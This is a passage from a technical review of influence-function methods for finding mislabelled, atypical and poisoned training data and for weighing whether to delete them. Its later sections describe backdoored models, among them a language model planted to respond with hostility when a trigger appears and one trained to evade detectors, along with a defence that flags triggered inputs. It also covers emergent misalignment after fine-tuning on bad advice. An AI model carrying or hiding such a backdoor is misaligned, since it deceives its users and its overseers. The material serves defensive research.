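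| | Labelled "car" | Labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the validation car | +0.065 | −0.285 |
| Influence on the validation truck | −0.058 | +0.293 |
| Marginal influence | +0.0075 | +0.0075 |
| Average absolute influence | 0.061 | 0.289 |
| GD-class | −0.058 | −0.285 |
| Self-influence | 0.065 | 1.365 |

Changing the label from "car" to "truck" makes the photograph harmful to the validation car and more helpful to the validation truck by the same amount, so its marginal influence does not change. Average absolute influence and GD-class become about five times larger in magnitude, while self-influence becomes 21 times larger because it multiplies the photograph's large residual by itself. The other signals multiply that residual by the small residuals of well-classified validation examples.

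In real data the cancellation is seldom exact, since a mislabelled car usually shares more features with cars than with trucks. Myrtakis and colleagues recommend adding up positive and negative influences separately. The paper may also simply rank the two signed signals, marginal influence and GD-class, in the wrong order. It defines positive influence as helpful, so mislabelled examples should score low on both, but it describes ranking every signal from highest to lowest. Unless the code reverses the signs of these two signals, mislabelled examples should end up near the bottom of their rankings.

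Early help and later harm can also cancel in TracIn's totals, and taking absolute values afterwards does not recover the lost information. Self-influence avoids this problem too, because every term in its sum is a squared length, so none can be negative.

### Why a fitted outlier can have little influence

The network examined for this, a ResNet-20, classified the foreign images with 100% accuracy, even though they look nothing like the rest of the dataset. All the foreign images in a training set came from one class of another dataset and had the same label, which makes them easy to learn. If several hundred pictures of trousers have the label "7", the network can learn to label trousers as "7" without disturbing what it has learned about digits.

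Once the model has learned this, the residuals and gradients of those pictures are close to zero. In the last-layer formula, an image with a probability of 0.99 for its recorded label has a self-influence of 0.0002 times its squared feature length. For a mislabelled image with a probability of 0.5 for its recorded label, the factor is 0.5. The first image would need features 50 times as long as the mislabelled image's to reach the same score, however strange it looks.

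Each picture of trousers also has hundreds of similar ones to support it, so its self-influence should be low even if measured by retraining.

The corrupted images probably went undetected for a related reason. A 3 with stripes across it is still labelled "3", and a network that recognises it despite the stripes has little to learn from it. Self-influence measures how badly the rest of the data predicts a label, not how unusual the input is.

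The rare classes need another explanation, because the only network examined for this almost never classified them correctly. On average, rare-class examples changed the parameters more than clean ones did, but other difficult examples may have scored even higher, which would keep the rare ones from the top of the ranking.

Myrtakis and colleagues also computed self-influence for each epoch separately. The scores from the first epoch identified every rare-class example in Jannis. On Forest Cover, the F1 score started at about 0.6 and then fell. Summing the scores over all epochs had obscured this early signal. This suggests that scores from early training are worth saving, although a researcher cleaning an unknown dataset would still have to guess which epochs to use.

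Unusual images can rank high among suspected label errors even when their labels are correct. George and colleagues applied TracIn to images of ten kinds of animal, and the least trusted image in each class included drawings of a cheetah and a wolf, and a coyote sitting in a bus. There was no large group of similar images with the same label to help the model predict them. Their labels were correct, so deleting every top-ranked image would have removed valid examples along with the errors.

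### Starting from a suspicious input

A search for planted data can also start from a test input that shows its effect. In data poisoning, an attacker adds training examples that make the model misbehave when an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. Engel and colleagues used kernel attribution to trace a network's decisions on poisoned test data back to the poisoned training data. They evaluated each kernel by the precision and recall of this tracing.

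Tracing unwanted behaviour back to poisoned training images is easier than screening a dataset for them. The investigator already has an image that triggers the behaviour, and the poisoned images cause it, so they should strongly influence the prediction for that image. Someone screening a dataset has no such image and does not know whether the data contains any poison. The picture of trousers labelled "7" has little influence on predictions for the digits in a validation set, but it might be easy to trace from a test picture of trousers.

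Panda and colleagues' experiment with biased instructions also started from the effect, in this case a language model's answers to ten questions about each topic. One planted example, a mostly friendly story about Joe Biden's childhood that ended on a note of doubt, was still hard to recognise. LESS, which averages gradient similarities over checkpoints, gave it a score of only 0.04. f-INE gave it 2.64 and ranked it in the top 10%, because the batches with and without the example had similar averages but clearly different distributions.

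*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method for finding suspicious test inputs instead of suspicious training examples. The method flags an input if no example in a small trusted set explains the model's output, and it does not need the original training data.

It uses the Bayesian influence function to measure how the losses on the trusted examples and on the test input vary together when the model changes slightly. The test input has no known label, so the researchers use the label the original model predicts. If the model recognises an aeroplane by its wings, changes that weaken this ability should raise the loss on both the trusted aeroplanes and the test image. If the model answers "aeroplane" because of a trigger, the two losses should vary more independently.

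The method computes the correlation of the losses for each pair. In the version that suits image classifiers best, it averages the correlations within each trusted class and takes the highest average, since a normal image should resemble at least one class. If the result is low, the method flags the input as anomalous.

Their theoretical argument starts from an approximation of the covariance of two losses,

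$$\operatorname{Cov}\approx\nabla L(z)^{\top}\left(\beta H+\gamma I\right)^{-1}\nabla L(z'),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data, and β and γ control how far the sampled models can move from the original. A backdoor has to leave ordinary predictions intact, or someone would notice the loss of accuracy. It should therefore rely mostly on parameter changes that hardly affect the trusted loss, which are the flat directions of $H$. Ordinary predictions depend on the steep directions. If the gradients of two inputs lay entirely in separate sets of directions, their covariance would be zero. In practice they overlap, so the separation is a matter of degree.

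Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this on image networks with seven kinds of planted backdoor and four datasets. They used the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which is

$$\frac{1+(\text{fall in attack success})-(\text{fall in clean accuracy})}{2},$$

with negative falls counted as zero. A defence that cuts the attack's success from 100% to 5% and costs 4 points of accuracy scores (1 + 0.95 − 0.04)/2 = 0.955, and doing nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best existing defence averaged 0.83. The best version of the new method that judges each input as it arrives averaged 0.93, and a version that also compares the test inputs with one another averaged 0.97. At 0.1% poisoning, the figures were only 0.59, 0.63 and 0.70.

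These ratings are somewhat optimistic for any detector that has to set a threshold, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, and someone defending a real system would not know which threshold that is.

The results for language models are reported as AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. One model had a backdoor that made it respond with hostility whenever a user's biography implied they were a software engineer. The method separated normal inputs from triggered ones with an AUROC of 0.982, while the best of four detectors that examine the model's internal activations reached 0.761. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the figures were 1.000 and 0.910.

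Using correlation may explain why this works where the signals that Myrtakis and colleagues tested failed. Correlation measures whether an input's loss changes in step with the others, after dividing out the size of the changes. An input that the model classifies confidently is therefore not missed merely because its gradient is small. Comparing training examples with a trusted set in the same way might pick out the trousers among the digits, which would be worth testing. This would take much more computation than self-influence, and it requires examples known to be normal.

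### Could cross-class support serve as a signal?

None of the screening experiments described here ranks training examples by how much they support other classes. Myrtakis and colleagues state that no existing influence signal accounts for both the sign of an influence and the class of the examples. Teso and colleagues come close by pairing a suspicious example with a training example from another class, but they look for opponents rather than supporters.

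The invented car photograph shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose the model gives a validation image of a dog probabilities of 0.10 for car, 0.05 for truck and 0.85 for dog. With its correct label, the car photograph is an opponent of the dog image, with an influence of −0.02. Mislabelled as a truck, it becomes a cross-class supporter with an influence of +0.03, because it now lowers the probability of car, the most likely wrong class for the dog image.

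However, the new support is only about a tenth as strong as the mislabelled photograph's opposition to real cars. It also depends on the probabilities the model gives the dog for other classes. If these were 0.05 for car and 0.10 for truck instead, the mislabelled photograph would oppose the dog, with an influence of about −0.05. Correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs can also support each other when the model confuses both with deer, so a screening rule based on cross-class support would flag them too.

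The signal would be useful if it found errors that self-influence misses. To test this, a researcher could take data with known errors, select a fixed number of examples by self-influence alone, select the same number by combining the two rankings, and count the wrong labels in each set. Errors made by labelling rules would be a more informative test than random flips, which leave little room for improvement. In Li, Li and Chen's CIFAR-10 experiment, only 295 of the 5,000 wrong labels lay outside the top fifth of the ranking.

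## Do atypical examples help a model generalise, and should they be removed?

Rare but correct examples often help a model generalise. Like mislabelled examples, they tend to have high self-influence, so deleting the highest-scoring examples without inspecting them may remove the only training data covering unusual cases.

### Four children in a hospital dataset

Koh and Liang created such a problem on purpose. They trained logistic regression to predict whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital within 30 days, using about 20,000 patient records with 127 features each. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of them had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had returned. The resulting model misclassified many of the children in the test set.

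The influence scores made the cause obvious, but the model's weights did not, because 14 features had a larger weight than the one that marks a patient as a child. For one misclassified child, picked at random, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential example. The child who had not returned strongly supported the correct label, while the other three strongly opposed it.

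All four records are correct, so the opponents are not errors. The table shows what the remaining training data would imply about children if someone deleted records based on these scores.

| Training data | Children | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 12.5% |
| After taking out 20 children | 4 | 75% |
| After also deleting the three opponents | 1 | 0% |
| After deleting the supporter instead | 3 | 100% |

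Deleting the three opponents would probably fix this prediction, but the model would then have no example of a child who returned. Screening by self-influence could do more damage because it could remove the best supporter, the child who did not return. That child probably has the highest self-influence of the four, since the other three did return. The right repair is to restore the 20 missing children to the training data.

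### Why memorising rare examples can pay

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that a model may have to memorise examples that look useless in order to predict well. He modelled the data as a mixture of many small groups, some common and many rare, and assumed that a model can't do well on a group without having seen a member of it. If the rare groups together make up a sizeable share of the data (a "long tail"), a model that ignores them will be much less accurate.

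Suppose 1,000 images in a training set of 50,000 each look like nothing else in the set. Of these, 300 each come from a different rare group that makes up one in 50,000 of all images, and the other 700 are oddities or errors that will never recur. A model that memorises all 1,000 can do better on the rare groups, which together make up 0.6% of new images. Memorising the other 700 does almost no harm, because hardly any new image resembles them. The model cannot memorise only the useful 300, because one image of each kind is not enough to determine which kinds will recur.

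The argument is weaker for data with many wrong labels, because memorising a wrong label does harm if similar inputs recur. It also doesn't apply to a person who can look at the image and may immediately recognise a car photographed from overhead.

### Removing memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image networks. Their memorisation score is self-influence measured by the chance of a correct prediction instead of the loss:

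$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

If a network recognises a car photographed from above in 98% of training runs that include the photograph and 20% of runs that leave it out, the photograph's score is 0.78.

The researchers estimated the scores with their random-subset method. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet. By their error bound, the typical error of a CIFAR-100 score is at most about 0.035.

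On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but the images with the highest scores included outliers and mislabelled examples as well as atypical ones. The 3.4 points are therefore a net effect, and removing only the atypical images may lower accuracy more. Feldman and Zhang suggest that random removal does less harm because most random images are easy and add little.

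They then looked for individual training images that made a large difference to individual test images. A pair counted if the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct prediction on the test image by at least 0.15. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, and 774 of these depended this strongly on only one training image. Removing all the training images in the pairs, at most 2% of the training set, had a large effect:

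| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Full training set | Without the training images in the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 test images | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 test images in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

These figures are averages over 100 runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers chose the training images because they helped this test set, so the same images would probably matter less for a new one. Some pairs were also artefacts of how the dataset was collected. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, although more than 80% of influences were below that level.

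A version of the experiment that used less compute failed. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The network had already learned features from the unusual images that placed them near the rest of their class. A low self-influence score computed this way is therefore poor evidence that an example is typical.

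*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) later extended the result to text. It used self-influence to rank training texts by how strongly they were memorised in three tasks, including judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In all three, removing the most memorised texts lowered test performance markedly more than removing random ones.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds another possible benefit. A model that has memorised two rare features separately may handle an input that combines them, even if that combination never appeared in training. Its experiments, in which small networks added the digits of three-digit numbers, supported this. Deleting a rare example could therefore hurt predictions for inputs that don't closely resemble it, and a search for similar pairs would miss this harm.

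### Only pairs with the same label

We can learn little about cross-class support from Feldman and Zhang's evidence, because they kept only pairs in which the training and test images had the same label. They explain that the long-tail theory covers only help within a group, and that the restriction reduces noise among the selected pairs. With 100 equally common classes, the restriction leaves 1% of all possible pairs.

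The restriction applies only to the selection of pairs, and the estimator doesn't require it. The same trained networks can be used to estimate influence between a dog and a cat as easily as between two cats, so looking for strong cross-class supporters would need no further training.

Removing the memorised images lowered accuracy by 2.54 points, of which 2.38 came from the 888 test images in the pairs. The remaining 0.16 points, spread over more than 9,000 other test images, are within the variation between runs. This suggests that the memorised images had almost no net effect outside their own pairs, either on their own class or on others. They may still have helped some of those test images and hurt as many others. The experiment did not test whether ordinary training images support other classes.

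### When memorising hides a shortcut

Memorising a correct example can also stop a model from learning what the example could have taught it. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that distinguishes cows from camels. In the training data, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The background is easier to learn than the animal, so the model learns it first, and the cows on sand become exceptions.

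A model can keep relying on the background if it can memorise these exceptions. In a simplified version of the problem, the background matched the label in 90% of training examples. When the inputs had no individual details, the model could fit the exceptions only by learning to recognise the animal, and it then did well on new exceptions too. When each input had its own random details, the model used them to memorise the exceptions, reaching zero training loss while still relying on the background. Bayat and colleagues prove both outcomes for a linear model under certain conditions on the amount of data and the strength of the background signal.

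This limits the case for memorisation, but it doesn't support deleting atypical examples. A cow on sand has high self-influence because a model that relies on the background predicts "camel" for it. Deleting all such examples would make the background match the label perfectly in the remaining data, so the model could fit that data without learning to recognise the animal.

Bayat and colleagues instead make the exceptions count for more. They get class probabilities for each example from models that did not train on it, and add the logarithms of these probabilities to the network's class scores during training. If such a model gives a cow on sand a probability of 0.9 for "camel" and 0.1 for "cow", the network being trained has to score "cow" 2.2 points above "camel" to give the two classes equal probability. The loss on this example therefore stays high until the network finds stronger evidence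 for "cow".

On photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds, this raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 66.4% to 88.1%. On photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy rose from 54.3% to 89.9%, although average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.3%. An earlier method that supplies the held-out predictions had already reached 88.1% and 89.1%, so most of the gain came from using such predictions, not from the new training loss.

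In a later presentation, Bayat and colleagues also describe a benign case, in which the model has already learned the true pattern and memorises only the remaining noise. *APEX* (2026) cites earlier research showing a related distinction, that more data can reduce a model's uncertainty about an atypical but valid example but not about a noisy one. A memorisation score combines both kinds of uncertainty.

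### Does deleting suspicious examples improve the model?

Deleting an error should help, but a list of suspected errors always contains some correct examples. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a cleaning method that sorts images into groups by their estimated risk of corruption and removes all but the safest group. When 5% of the CIFAR-10 images were corrupted, the version with two groups removed about 10% of the clean images, or roughly two clean images for every corrupted one it removed.

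Versions with three and four groups removed 30% and 33% of the clean images. But when Chen and colleagues made all the versions remove the same number of images, their precision was almost identical. So a method can appear to spare more good data only because it removes less. Clean but difficult images accounted for many of the mistaken removals when corruption was rare, and hardly any when it was severe. Atypical examples are therefore most at risk in fairly clean datasets, which also benefit least from cleaning.

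Cleaning can work less well on real labels than on deliberately planted errors. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes an attempt to clean data on 870,514 apps, used for a model that predicts which apps will disappear from the store. With all the data, the model's AUROC was 0.7927.

| Apps removed from the training data | Fall in AUROC |
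|---|---|
| Flagged by all three detectors (7,598 apps) | 0.0003 |
| Flagged by a detector based on inconsistent predictions | 0.0232 |
| Flagged by any detector | 0.0228 |

None of the removals improved the model. The first group was under 1% of the data, too small to change the overall result much even if every label in it was wrong. The larger groups evidently contained useful examples. The test set had wrong labels too, which may have hidden some of the benefit of cleaning.

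Mistaken deletions also affect some groups more than others. Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorisation will hurt under-represented groups most, because the model has few other examples of them to learn from. According to *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), detectors tend to confuse examples from small classes with mislabelled ones. Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match how often it is right, helped the detectors tell them apart.

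Some evidence supports selecting data by influence. In a course project, *How to Achieve Higher Accuracy with Less Training Points?*, Yang, Pani and Zhang (2025) trained logistic regression on film reviews and then had 2,768 more reviews to add. Adding all of them raised test accuracy from 61.4% to 62.7%. Adding only the 60% that were estimated to help on a validation set raised it to 64.4%. This result comes from one small dataset and a simple model, but the selection used each review's effect on other reviews, which is a better reason to leave out an example than high self-influence.

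Deletion is most justified when a person has confirmed that an input is corrupted or does not belong in the dataset. If only the label is wrong, correcting it is usually better than deleting the example, because the input may be rare. An overhead photograph of a car labelled "truck" becomes a useful atypical example once it is relabelled "car". If nobody can inspect the suspect examples, the researcher can at least compare the effect of deleting them with the effect of deleting the same number of random examples, both overall and for each class.

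### Helping one class and hurting another

A single total of a training example's effects can hide how they differ between classes. In the hospital data, the training examples of the three children who returned oppose the correct prediction for a child who did not return, but they would support the correct prediction for a child who did.

*CS-SHAPLEY* (Schoch, Xu and Ji, 2022) shows two training images from the same class that changed overall accuracy by the same amount. The first raised accuracy on its own class, while the second lowered it and raised accuracy on the other class. Schoch and colleagues argue that the second image deserves a lower value because it may be mislabelled or otherwise noisy.

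Their method builds on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that averages how much an example adds to every possible subset of the training data. The usual measure of what it adds is overall accuracy. CS-Shapley replaces this with

$$v = a_{\text{in}}\,e^{a_{\text{out}}},$$

where $a_{\text{in}}$ is the number of correct predictions on the example's own class and $a_{\text{out}}$ the number on all other classes, each divided by the size of the whole evaluation set.

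Suppose there are 100 evaluation examples, 50 in each of two classes, and the model gets 40 right in each. The value is then 0.4 × e^0.4, or 0.597. The table shows two additions that each raise overall accuracy by one percentage point.

| Correct in own class | Correct in other class | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 39 | 0.620 | +0.024 |
| 39 | 42 | 0.594 | −0.003 |

The formula gives little credit for cross-class support. For small changes, one more correct prediction on another class counts $a_{\text{in}}$ times as much as one on the example's own class. With ten equally common classes, $a_{\text{in}}$ cannot exceed 0.1, so it counts at most a tenth as much. Schoch and colleagues deliberately require any accuracy on the example's own class to outweigh even perfect accuracy on the others, and they prove that essentially only this formula meets that requirement and one further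 condition.

In tests with nine datasets and four kinds of classifier, CS-Shapley was better than three earlier data valuation methods at finding noisy labels and ranking data for removal in almost all conditions. These results support using the formula to find bad data, but they don't show that help to other classes is worthless, because the formula gives such help less weight by design.

In *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use influence functions to give each training example a separate score for its total influence on each class in a validation set. An example with only positive scores helps every class, one with only negative scores hurts every class, and one with mixed scores helps some classes and hurts others.

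They first tried this on 600 artificial points in two classes that a straight line could separate, after flipping 70 of the labels. The mislabelled points had negative scores for both classes, whereas most of the correct points helped one class and hurt the other. A wrong label deep inside the other class probably makes the model less confident on both sides of the line. But mislabelled examples don't always have negative scores for both classes. The mislabelled car in the earlier invented example hurt cars but strongly helped trucks, so a rule that deletes only examples with negative scores for every class would keep it.

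Nahin and colleagues then checked the scores by retraining on two image and two text datasets. For each class, they removed the 10% of training examples with the most helpful or most harmful influence on it and measured the change in accuracy on every class. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation above 0.8.

On CIFAR-10, each such comparison covers 100 pairs of target class and affected class, and the two classes are the same in only ten. If the scores had been informative only for those ten pairs, the correlation would have been at most about 0.27. The scores therefore also predicted effects on classes other than the target. This is some of the best retraining evidence that examples influence predictions across classes. However, the researchers grouped examples by the class they affected, not by their own labels, so the result does not isolate supporters from other classes.

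Mixed scores are also a reason to prefer reweighting to deletion. If one example has scores of +3 and −1 for two classes and another has −1 and +3, each looks harmful to one class, but their scores add up to +2 for each class. Nahin and colleagues weight every training example to help selected classes while limiting the estimated harm to the rest.

When they applied these weights during training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on two weak classes rose from 69.9% to 81.1% and from 66.7% to 74.3% in one epoch. But this compares the model with itself an epoch earlier, and ordinary training might have improved those classes too. The method can correct temporary drops in some classes, but it made almost no difference to average accuracy at the end of training. A direct comparison in the final epoch gave 83.1% with the weights and 83.0% with ordinary training.

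### Bad advice without class labels

Text used to train a language model usually has no class label, so "another class" has no clear meaning. Researchers can still ask whether a training example affects answers on a different subject, and whether removing it changes the model's behaviour.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied this for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, they trained the language model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate the answers. More than 95% of its answers were acceptable before this training, but about 45% were misaligned afterwards.

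The influence score here measures a training example's effect on the model's behaviour rather than on the loss for a labelled test example. The researchers compared harmful and harmless answers to the same question, found the parameter changes that would make the harmful answers more likely, and measured how far each training example pushed the model in that direction. They then removed a fifth of the training data and retrained the model 12 times for each selection.

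| Training examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| The 20% rated least harmful by WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful text. Removing the examples it rated most harmful barely changed the rate. In a separate test with equal amounts of good and bad advice, WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998, against 0.917 for the influence scores). Yet the influence scores were at least as useful for changing the model's behaviour, so recognising bad data is a different task from finding the data that does the most damage.

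Removing the most influential fifth of the examples still left about 40% of answers misaligned, so this kind of filtering did not make the data safe. A model trained only on the low-influence examples also became misaligned. Part of the difference in misalignment came from how well the model learned the bad advice itself. After training on only the least influential 20% of examples, it gave bad career advice in slightly under 80% of cases, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

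The rankings also depended on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores from another model still helped with filtering, but generally less than scores from the model to be retrained. Schoch and colleagues had found that Shapley values transferred between classifiers, so an example's importance may depend more on the model in this setting than in theirs.

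Paulo and colleagues looked for features that made some bad advice more influential. An example's length and the model's loss on it were weak predictors of its influence. They then had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. The more influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate, and selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence. The researchers conclude that they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential. They also scored each example separately, so they can't tell whether certain kinds of bad advice do more harm in combination.
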